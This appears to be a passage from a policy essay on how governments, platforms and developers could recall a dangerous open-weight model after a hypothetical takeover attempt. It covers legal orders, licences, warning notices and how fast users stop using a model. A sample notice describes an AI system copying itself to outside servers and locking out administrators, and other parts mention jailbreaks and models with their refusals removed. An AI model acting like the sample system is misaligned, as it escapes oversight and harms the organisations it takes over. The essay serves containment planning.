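Releasing a model as open source does not protect the developer from Article 93. The Act's open-source exemption frees providers from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk, and the larger model in the hypothetical case very probably would. The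 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences require some users to make a separate commercial agreement, as Kimi K3's does.

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless its model is open source and below the systemic-risk level. For a large Chinese or American model, the Commission should therefore have someone in the EU to send its request to, though that representative can't delete copies other people have downloaded.

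Other EU rules cover some of the people whom Article 93 misses. If an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 lets national authorities order its providers, distributors and deployers to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. That power covers a business running a derivative, but an authority has to use it one system at a time, and the Act exempts many open-source systems. National authorities can also order hosting platforms to remove illegal content, and the Digital Services Act requires the platforms to report how they responded. A model that the Commission had asked its provider to withdraw might count as illegal content, but nobody has tested that argument.

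### The US order to remove DeepSeek

The closest thing to a government recall of an open-weight model came in 2026, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove the ones they had. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows the government to keep risky suppliers out of its own systems. DHS made the order public on 19 October.

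The DHS order covers more than DeepSeek's own app. Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), and exclude DeepSeek from approved product lists and online marketplaces. The order does not apply to national security systems or, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, to purchases by the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Separate orders cover those purchases. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the military and intelligence orders define the banned products differently, and the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed with DeepSeek.

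#### How fast it worked

Agencies had to remove the products "immediately" or seek an exception. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), they had 60 days from the order's issue to request one by naming the product, giving reasons such as the effect on critical work, and proposing other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request in writing. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until they had removed the products.

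If the 60 days ran from the date of signing, they ended on 22 September, almost a month before the public could read the order. Agencies may have received it privately in July, but their software suppliers presumably did not know about it. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice does not make clear how to count the 60 days.

Contractors might take up to a further three months to see an order. Their contracts require them to check a government website for new orders at least once every three months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Once a contractor knows of an order, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or its subcontractors supplied any banned product or used one in government work. It then has three business days to report anything it finds, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

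That is far too slow for the first days after a takeover attempt, although DHS was not treating DeepSeek as an emergency. DHS has a quicker power for emergencies. In December 2020, after hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' network software, CISA issued an emergency directive that told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. A similar directive could name a recalled model and its known derivatives, but it would bind only those civilian agencies.

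#### Which modified copies it covers

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could cover only products that run a DeepSeek model. A broader reading would add models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights, and the broadest would also add models trained on text that DeepSeek's models wrote. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, call the treatment of the last two groups unclear. They ask, for example, whether agencies will also have to give up NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek models.

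An agency would struggle to apply even the narrow reading. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* points out that affected software may be hard to identify when a developer runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines. The agency would see a chatbot or a document search tool and have to rely on the supplier's word about the model behind it. The supplier may not know either, because many derivatives on Hugging Face have no declared parent.

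A recall order could avoid much of this by attaching a list of named models and file hashes. Agencies would compare what they run against the list, and investigators could add to it as they found more derivatives through provenance tests. The list would give agencies and suppliers a starting point, but the order would still need a general phrase to cover unlisted derivatives. It would also need a separate rule for distilled models, because testing their behaviour is a better guide than their ancestry.

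#### Whether the law fits a takeover attempt

DHS based its order mostly on concerns about DeepSeek's servers and apps. Bot Mutiny quotes concerns that prompts may end up in China, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, and that DeepSeek's iPhone app has serious flaws. An agency that runs the downloaded weights on its own server sends nothing to China. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would affect local copies too, but this is a small part of its case.

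A takeover attempt would raise a different problem, because the statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that a person may sabotage or manipulate a product, and an AI system acting on its own is not a person. Government lawyers might argue that other people could exploit the model's dangerous tendency. That would probably be enough for a foreign developer's model, but they would have more trouble with an American developer that had made an honest mistake.

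Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order affects even contractors only in their government work. In early 2026 President Trump said that contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and Mayer Brown responded that orders of this type are not supposed to restrict a contractor's commercial activity. So a company could remove a recalled model from the system it built for one agency and keep it in every other product.

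The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to small American carriers. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" that equipment years after the first official warning. The committees expect models to be worse in one respect, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They estimate that replacing a derivative can take months of work.

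The comparison overstates the difficulty for ordinary uses, since a business can often switch an email assistant to another model in a day or so, without replacing equipment on radio masts. It fits better where a company has spent months fine-tuning a model and testing it with its other software. A single deadline for both kinds of user would either give the first more time than it needs or be impossible for the second to meet.

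China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the DeepSeek order and threatened "all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The ministry would probably react the same way to an American recall of a Chinese model, even after a real incident, unless investigators had shared their evidence first.

### The night Fable 5 went offline

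In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could stop a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June that barred any foreign national from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

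The government did not give its reasons in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It objected that such a narrow problem should not force the withdrawal of a model that hundreds of millions of people used (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic still complied, taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and access was back (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*), so the models were offline for up to 19 days.

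If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same letter would have had little effect on copies on other people's machines. The law might not have applied either, because American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. When the Commerce Department wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, it excluded published weights, and it abandoned the rule that May.

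California's legislature faced the same limit when it wrote a shutdown rule. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The duty would have covered only the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

Keeping the reason for a recall secret is also less of a problem with a closed model, because the government only has to convince or compel one company. A recall of published weights would depend on thousands of people in many countries, most of whom could ignore a directive that came without evidence. Publishing the evidence might take the government a few more days and reveal methods to people who would misuse them, but few foreign deployers would shut down a working product because of an unexplained letter from the US government.

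### Orders against hosts and cloud companies

An order to the companies that distribute and run a model would reach many more copies than an order to its developer. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that some US officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. A campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, opposed these restrictions. The government's voluntary safety review for advanced models then apparently excluded open-weight models.

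MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea but that the government should be able to ban a particular model that fails a safety assessment. His critics reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because everyone else would download the files from abroad. MacCarthy answers that people need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them, and that US law reaches Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argues that laws against pirated films also fail to stop everyone but still push piracy to places that ordinary companies avoid.

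His argument is strong for a model the size of K3 but weak for one that fits on a laptop. He also underrates other sources of the files, such as ModelScope and the archives of Civitai's banned models. But most businesses would obey a ban, and they run many of the copies that a responder most wants to stop.

The US Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology supplied from countries it treats as foreign adversaries, a power that could support such an order against some foreign models. In June 2024 it used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It banned new US sales from 20 July and updates to existing software from 29 September, but told customers they would not be punished for continuing to use what they had. A similar order could bar American platforms from distributing a Chinese model and American inference providers from selling access to it. The power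 would not cover even a dangerous model if its developer were American or French.

Without an order, the risk of liability gives a host little reason to act. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over material that users upload. The courts have not settled whether the law covers model weights, and it doesn't prevent federal criminal prosecution. A platform that left a recalled model up after a government warning would take a larger legal risk than one that didn't know about the problem, but how much larger is unclear.

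### China's draft export rules

China's government could give Moonshot, DeepSeek and the ModelScope platform orders that no other government can, because all three are within its jurisdiction. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend services offered to the public in China. In October 2026 the government also proposed controls on sending advanced AI abroad.

China's draft export controls cover 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ operations of training computation, two trillion weights and a top-10 place worldwide on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3 is above the size threshold. The controls would not cover access through an app, a website or an API.

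Open-weight releases would get special treatment. China's commerce ministry told the *South China Morning Post* that it would speed up licensing for open-source technology and clear it immediately on filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found it unclear what that promise would mean in practice. Brand and Lambert think the reaction to the draft was overblown, but they report a worry that the government could later use the same framework to control its AI industry more tightly.

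The draft rules would do very little to help recall a model. Shivam cites an analysis by the website Developers Digest that the rules would exempt weights already available to the public, so they would not affect K3 copies abroad. They might even delay a fix, because Moonshot's corrected version of a dangerous model could count as a new export, which foreign users would have to wait for a Chinese ministry to clear. This would do no harm if the ministry kept its promise of immediate clearance during a diplomatic row.

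Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November 2026, and no final version appears to have been published. The thresholds and the exemption could still change.

### Deletion orders and app suspensions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to destroy AI models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had allegedly used customers' pictures to train face recognition without proper consent. The company had to delete the pictures and any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. A recall order with the same wording would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of a model, regardless of how much of the original they contained.

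But the order bound only Everalbum, which still held its models. The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over its use of face recognition on shoppers, went a little further by requiring Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. A recall order could similarly require a developer to pass the instruction on to every licensee and platform it knows of. But those third parties would only be receiving a request from a company, and the order would not bind them.

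The FTC orders deletion to take away the benefit of misused data, so it would need a new legal theory for a model that was trained on lawful data but behaved dangerously. It might argue that the release was an unfair practice that caused substantial harm. These cases also take too long for an emergency. After investigating Everalbum, the FTC announced a settlement in January 2021 and finalised it in May.

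Ordering a developer to delete its own copies could also be a mistake, because investigators need the original weights for provenance tests and the developer's training records can help identify derivatives. The responder would do better to order the developer to preserve everything and stop distributing it.

South Korea's privacy regulator used a milder measure in February 2025. On 15 February, about two weeks after the regulator first asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, DeepSeek's app became unavailable to new users in Korean app stores. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The country's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February, according to The Korea Times.

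The suspension stopped new downloads from the app stores, but download counts don't show whether existing users stopped using the app. It also didn't affect DeepSeek's weights, which any Korean company could still get from Hugging Face and run on its own servers. Leaving them up was reasonable, since the regulator was concerned about where personal data went, and a locally run model keeps it in the country. In a takeover attempt, the locally run copies would be the greater concern.

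### What the licence lets a developer demand

A developer can make demands without waiting for a government if its licence allows it to. Most licences give it little to work with.

| Licence | Example | Can the developer end it? | Must users update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | It has no clause for this | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Reflection's Beam-1.0 | No, the copyright licence is irrevocable | No |
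| Llama 3 Community License | Meta's Llama 3 | Only if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model | No |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion | The developer may restrict uses that break its terms | Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |

The Llama licence combines termination with a duty to delete, but Meta can invoke these provisions only against a user who has broken the terms. A hospital that used the model properly could keep it even if the model turned out to be dangerous. The Open RAIL-M licence comes closer to what a recall needs because it requires users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. If the developer published a corrected version, a user who knowingly stayed on the old one would arguably be in breach. The wording leaves room for a company that would need months to repeat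 its fine-tuning, which is probably fair, but a careless company could use the same excuse.

No licence in the table lets a developer end everyone's rights on the grounds that the model has proved unsafe. The recall clause suggested earlier would end the right to redistribute a model, and it could also end the right to use it. Businesses would have good reason to distrust a clause that let a developer withdraw a model at will, because the developer could use it to push them onto a paid service. The House committees already warn that Chinese developers are tightening terms for large commercial users as adoption grows. Letting only an outside body named in the licence declare a recall would partly address that worry, but some companies would still choose an MIT-licensed model for the certainty.

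The recall clause would also have to stay in the licence each time someone uploads a derivative. Uploaders sometimes replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, so many people would receive a derivative with no sign that the clause had ever applied, and they might infringe the original terms without knowing it. It also isn't certain that copyright protects model weights, since a training program rather than a person produces them. If it doesn't, the developer can enforce the licence only as a contract against people who agreed to it, which leaves out anyone who got the files from a friend.

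A licence is more useful as a ground for a platform to remove files, or for a company's lawyers to tell engineers to stop using a model, than as a basis for lawsuits. A developer would have to find each user and prove what they were running before a court could act.

### Holders no order reaches

**Unidentified users** are the largest group. An order must be addressed to someone, and nobody knows who has a small model on their laptop. A law could instead forbid everyone to possess a listed model, much as many countries forbid possession of child abuse images. Honest holders would then have a reason to delete their copies once they heard of the law. It would also make criminals of people who had legally downloaded the model months earlier and hadn't heard of the ban, so legislators would need to include a grace period and a way to hand over or delete copies without penalty. Police could enforce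 the law only when they came across a copy for some other reason.

People who use a model for crime would ignore an order to stop using it. The House committees cite reports that an attacker used a penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. A ban on the model would not deter someone already prepared to break into a bank.

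A government may be unable to compel foreign deployers even when it can identify them. A logistics company in Brazil running a Chinese model has no duty to obey the US Commerce Department, and a Brazilian court might take months to act on a foreign request, if it acted at all. An order to a multinational cloud company's headquarters may affect its data centres abroad, but customers can move to a local provider. MacCarthy sees international cooperation, especially with China, as the only real remedy. He expects it to work for narrow technical dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control, even while Washington and Beijing argue about chips. China's commerce ministry called for full use of the two countries' AI dialogue in the same statement in which it denounced the DeepSeek order. Agreeing on a shared list of recalled models before one is needed would be a modest step for that dialogue.

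Even where the law is clear, a government cannot enforce it against a developer that has closed or cannot be found. Many derivatives come from anonymous accounts that published one model and never returned. In these cases the government has nobody to fine under Article 93 or name in a deletion order. It can still order the platform to remove the files and order any provider it finds running them to stop. Private copies remain, and their owners will stop using them only if they hear about the danger and believe it.

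## Warning users and choosing when to do it

A public warning can reach people whom no platform, provider or government can identify, although they are free to ignore it.

There appears to be no standard form for a warning to users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls for "ecosystem-level responses" if a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, but doesn't set out whom to warn, what to include or who should act first. It also leaves loss of control off its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk.

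### What a useful notice contains

A deployer who receives a notice needs to know which versions it covers, what the model did, how sure the investigators are, what to switch off first, what to keep for them and what to use instead. In the hypothetical case, the first notice might look like this, with invented names and details:

> **Disconnect Example-L and all models made from it**
>
> Notice 1, Tuesday, 14:00 UTC. We will publish an update by 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, even if we have nothing new.
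>
> **Affected:** Example-L 1.0 and every fine-tuned, quantized or merged version of it. The attached list has the names and SHA-256 hashes of the 2,140 versions we know of. A file that is not on the list may still be affected.
>
> **What happened:** On Sunday, a system running one of these models copied itself to other organisations' servers without permission and locked out the administrators.
>
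> **How sure we are:** We found the model's weights on two of the servers, so we are confident that it was Example-L or a derivative. We do not know which, or whether a person told it to do this. We have no reports of similar behaviour from Example-S, the laptop version, but it had the same training. Treat it the same way if it can run commands or use the internet.
>
> **Do first:** If your copy can run commands, send messages or use the internet, cut that machine's network connection now. If you cannot, switch the machine off. From a different machine, cancel every password and access key the model could use. If the affected machine is still on, save a copy of its memory (if you know how), then stop the model. If your copy only answers questions that people type in, stop it today.
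>
> **Keep:** The model files, prompts, outputs, and records of commands and network traffic since last Friday. Do not use any copy of the model to search them.
>
> **Use instead:** An older model from a different developer. We suggest three in the attached list. No corrected version of Example-L exists yet, so do not install anything described as one.
>
> **Report:** Call the national cybersecurity agency if your copy has done anything you cannot explain. You can check that this notice is genuine on the agency's and the developer's websites.

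Deployers need the hashes because a model's name often doesn't identify a version. Software can request a model by a name that always returns the latest files, and *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) notes that nobody can then tie a run to a fixed version. A company that has requested "the latest" for three months may have run several versions. It can compare the hashes with the files still on its machines, though a file that doesn't match could still be an altered copy of the recalled model.

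Parts of a first notice will probably turn out to be wrong. If investigators later trace the behaviour to one company's fine-tuning, they will have to withdraw the warning for thousands of other models. Owners are more likely to believe the correction if the first notice stated what was still uncertain.

Deployers should disconnect the system from the network before stopping the model. Disconnecting it keeps it from reaching other machines, while switching off the power also erases its memory, which might hold the instructions it was following. But a deployer who can't disconnect the system should switch it off and lose that evidence rather than leave it online.

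Many users will switch to whatever replacement the notice suggests. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied how software projects on GitHub moved off hosted models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had shut down. Of the changes that named a new model, 8% went to a different provider, and most of the rest went to the retired model's designated successor. In a recall, a successor from the same developer is a poor choice for the first few days, because nobody yet knows what caused the behaviour and the successor may share it.

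Switching is also much harder for users who have fine-tuned a model. Kim found that their projects needed a median of 693 new lines of code, compared with 6 for projects that only sent prompts to a model. The 693 figure comes from only 62 cases, but a company that has fine-tuned a model won't finish switching in a day. The notice could suggest that it use an unmodified model or do the work by hand until it has repeated the fine-tuning.

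### Getting the notice to the right person

E-mail alone will miss many deployers. Kim notes that providers send retirement notices to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has since left. Several developers learned of a retirement only when their software began to return errors.

Errors can go unnoticed too. Two coders confirmed 180 changes as genuine moves off a retired model, and in 14 of them the software had hidden the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A recall that relies on the model's disappearance to alert people would miss the owners of such software, although the software would no longer be using the model.

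Open-weight models have no account holders to notify, so a warning has to appear wherever people use the model. Inference providers could attach it to each response, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio could check a model's hash against a public list each time they load it. This check would miss altered files and would not run in old copies of those programs. Phoning important deployers is safer than e-mailing them, because a business might use the recalled model to sort its e-mail, and the model could then process the notice before anyone reads it.

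Criminals will probably send fake notices with links to a "corrected" model containing malicious code. Publishing the real notice on at least two well-known sites lets people check whether a notice they receive is real.

### How quickly people move off a withdrawn model

Kim's study has the best measurements of response, though it covers hosted models that stopped working on a fixed date. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown. Of those, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. These figures suggest that about a quarter of all the changes had happened by a week after the shutdown and about 63% by three months after.

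Even this is partly too optimistic, because projects that never changed their code don't appear in the data, and partly too pessimistic, because some projects had stopped using the model before they cleaned up their code. The notices concerned routine retirements, and people would presumably react faster to news of a takeover attempt. But all these projects lost access to the model whether or not they reacted, whereas downloaded weights keep working.

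Firm cut-offs seem to prompt developers to act. In the week after each of three Claude models shut down, developers made 25 times as many changes as in a typical week beforehand. Google moved the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Kim found no jump around either date, although the shutdown may have been gradual. Blocking a recalled model at the inference provider may therefore alert customers more effectively than the notice, which is mainly needed to explain what has happened.

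Research on software libraries may be a closer comparison, because an outdated library function usually keeps working. Kim cites a study by Sawant and colleagues, who found that Java developers largely ignored warnings about outdated functions and never updated most of the code that used them.

Projects that use open models rarely remove them. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) examined 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects. They found that projects changed models between 14.4% of the pairs of consecutive releases they compared, and software libraries between 38.1%. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 89% were additions, 8% were removals and 3% replaced one model with another. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes, and mentioned the retirement of a model or feature in only 12 of those.

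These projects had little reason to remove a model, so the figures show their habits, not how they would respond to a safety warning. The most frequently added model was a version of BERT, which is small and harmless. But the habit means that a project may contain old models its current developers have forgotten, and they would have to search their code to find out whether a notice applied to them.

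New users move on to other models much faster than existing projects do. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the platform's 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next. Demand for a recalled model might therefore fade within months even without a takedown, while older projects keep using their copies.

No study appears to have measured how quickly users of an open model move to a corrected version. Consumer product recalls give a rough idea of how differently companies and private owners respond. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that about 65% of recalled products had been dealt with overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The 6% probably understates how many consumers stopped using the product, because many people throw a cheap item away without telling anyone. A similar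 gap seems likely between inference providers and people who run models on their own laptops.

### Withdrawals that nobody explained

In April 2019, two image collections, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, went offline without a clear warning to users, after critics said the creators had collected the images without proper consent. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces. Researchers used both to train and test systems that recognise people.

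Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), read a 20% sample of the papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or their derivatives. Among papers published in 2020, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M, which implies roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. They regard their counts as minimums because they could not find every derivative.

MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives. No remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC was found, but two derived collections still contained its images. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that an earlier post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that had used DukeMTMC data since its removal, 116 of them through derived collections. Removing every copy of a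 base model could similarly leave most of its use unaffected if people mainly run derivatives.

The owners of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did not clearly tell people to stop using the datasets. The MS-Celeb-1M website was left with only filler text, and its licence, which banned redistribution, disappeared with the original content. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". The DukeMTMC address stopped working, and one of the dataset's creators apologised, but not through an official channel.

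Peng and colleagues think that this silence may have confused users and contributed to the continued use. They had no clearly explained withdrawal to compare it with, so they can't show that a good notice would have worked better. Some of the 2020 papers also probably came from projects that began before the removal. Still, a researcher who found a dead link in 2020 had no way of learning that the creators had withdrawn the data for ethical reasons, and a deployer who finds a dead model page would have the same problem.

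### The first 72 hours

Announcing a recall before the files are offline gives people time to save them, as Civitai's users did. Removing the files without an announcement leaves deployers running a dangerous model without knowing it. The responder has three main options:

| Order | First 6 hours | Rest of the first day | Second and third days | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn first | Publish the notice and ask platforms and providers to act | Platforms and providers remove the model as they respond | Update the notice and chase those who haven't responded | The system is still spreading, or the news has leaked |
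| Remove first | Ask platforms and providers to stop supplying the model | Contact known deployers privately | Publish the notice | The model is a few days old and nearly all its holders are known |
| Remove and warn together | Call the main platforms and providers privately and agree a time | Take the files offline and publish the notice within the same hour | Add newly found derivatives and update the notice | Investigators have contained the system, but many other copies are running |

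Warning users before taking a model down adds relatively few downloads once the model has been out for three months. If people have downloaded it at a steady rate, one more day online adds about 1% to the total, and a rush at ten times that rate would add about 11%. Those extra downloads would be riskier than average, because some of the people rushing to get the model would want it for what it did in the incident. But if the system is still copying itself to new machines, giving the people who run those machines a few hours' warning matters more than keeping the files from new downloaders. The same is true of a laptop-sized model that already exists in countless copies.

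Investigators should cut off any machines they have already identified before they publish, because the system itself might read the notice.

**Removing the model before warning users** is hard to keep quiet. Programs that download the model each time they start would fail within minutes, and their owners would ask why. A responder who plans to stay silent for three days may have only a few hours before rumours spread. This order suits a large model released so recently that a few inference providers account for nearly all its use. It may also suit cases where investigators are close to catching a person who directed the attempt. A legal duty to report the incident might limit how long the warning can be delayed.

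**Removing the files and warning users at the same time** is the best choice for the hypothetical case if the system is contained. The private stage beforehand should be short and involve few people. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking the news, telling 10 would carry an 18% risk of a leak, and telling 100 an 87% risk. This is a reason to call only the largest platforms and providers in advance, and to tell the uploaders of derivatives only once the files are offline.

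Some developers already have security partners they could contact after an incident. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights. The same partners could check a draft notice or warn their own customers.

Other developers may not respond. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard found a way round the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and told Moonshot, but had not heard back. Moonshot didn't reply to CBS News either. A takeover attempt would be much more urgent, but a plan that needs the developer's agreement could stall in the same way. The responder should set a deadline of an hour or two and then go ahead without the developer.

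If word gets out during the private stage, the responder should publish the notice at once, even if some of the files are still online. The notice will be incomplete, but deployers who hear only a rumour won't know what to disconnect.

### Whether a detailed warning advertises the model

Some people will object that a detailed notice tells criminals which model to get. The hash list could also help them confirm that a copy is genuine, as the hashes in the Civitai archive did.

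The objection is weaker if the model acted on its own, because most criminals want a tool that does what they ask rather than one that tries to take control for itself. They also have many alternatives. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models whose refusals have been removed. These are only a partial substitute, because they aren't necessarily capable of a serious attack.

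If a person directed the attempt, the objection would be much stronger, because the notice would advertise a model that had carried out a sophisticated attack on request. Investigators may have to publish before they know whether a person directed it.

Even if a public warning alerts criminals to a dangerous model, the copies already running are the more urgent danger. A criminal who reads the warning still has to find the files, get them running and plan an attack, while a copy that already has a company's passwords and an internet connection could act immediately. If thousands of such copies share the same harmful tendency, each hour of delay gives all of them more time to act. This argument doesn't hold for a model that hardly anyone is running yet, so in that case a responder might reasonably tell the few known deployers privately and publish much less.

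Investigators can also leave out of a warning most of what would help an attacker. A deployer needs the versions, the hashes and the signs that a machine has been taken over. The exact prompts, the software around the model and the steps that led to the attempt matter mainly to people who want to repeat it, so investigators could share these only with security teams that have agreed to keep them private. Deployers could then check their own machines for signs of a takeover, but they would have to ask one of those teams to test whether their derivative would behave the same way.

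## Checking what is still running

After a warning goes out, responders need to know whether people have stopped using the model. Nobody can inspect every copy, so the evidence has to come from download requests, publicly accessible servers, and the outputs of public AI services.

### What a download count measures

The download count on every Hugging Face model page is a poor measure of use. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform adds one whenever someone requests a particular file, usually a small settings file called config.json. Requesting only the file's details also counts, so a program that checks for a new version every morning could add 30 downloads a month without fetching any weights. The platform also counts every file in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, so someone who copies a page with 20 compressed versions adds 20 downloads.

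Repeat requests like these seem to make up most of the total. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) reports 45.4 billion downloads across the platform as of 1 October 2025. Longpre and colleagues, who ignored a user's repeat downloads on the same day, counted only about 2 billion by August 2025 (their paper gives both 1.7 and 2.2 billion). They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, but those account for 2.4% of the total.

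Hugging Face's download count also misses a lot of use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that cloud companies keep their own copies and that traffic on other platforms, such as ModelScope, doesn't appear. A user on Hugging Face's forum complained in *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted* that the platform didn't count files downloaded through a direct link. Copies that people share privately aren't counted either. A file downloaded but never opened counts as much as one in constant use.

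Lambert and Brand still find that downloads follow much the same trends as other data on use. Before a takedown, the counts can help a responder decide which derivatives to deal with first. They don't help afterward, because a disabled page gets no new downloads however many copies are running. Even a falling count is weak evidence that use is falling. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users noticed all-time totals going down, and a reply advised treating the drop as a revision of the figures.

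The platform's request logs would be more useful. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives an organisation a record of every request for its models, including the time, country, software used and an anonymised account or network address. The developer in the hypothetical case could use it to estimate how many separate accounts and addresses had fetched the base model, and in which countries. If the platform kept logging requests after it took the page offline, the number of addresses still requesting the model would give a rough count of programs that nobody had updated. Most owners of derivatives won't have paid for the service, so Hugging Face would have to supply the logs for their models.

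A company gets less help checking which models its own staff have downloaded. The dashboard described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists how much data each member of an organisation has downloaded and when they last downloaded any, but not which models. A laptop-sized model of a few gigabytes would not stand out the way a 1.5-terabyte download would.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, accepts requests only from its own machine by default. Changing one setting opens it to other machines, which can include the whole internet if no firewall blocks them. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, searched for these exposed servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Covering the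 study in January, The Hacker News (2026) put China's share at just over 30%. Hugging Face is not accessible in China, so its download counts would be an especially poor measure of how much models are used there.

An exposed server will list the models it holds for anyone who asks. SentinelLABS found that Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether it counted sightings, servers or days. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size, on 26% of servers, and 72% of the compression formats it saw used about 4 bits per weight. A survey like this would work for the small model in the hypothetical case, but it would find almost no copies of the large one, which needs a data centre.

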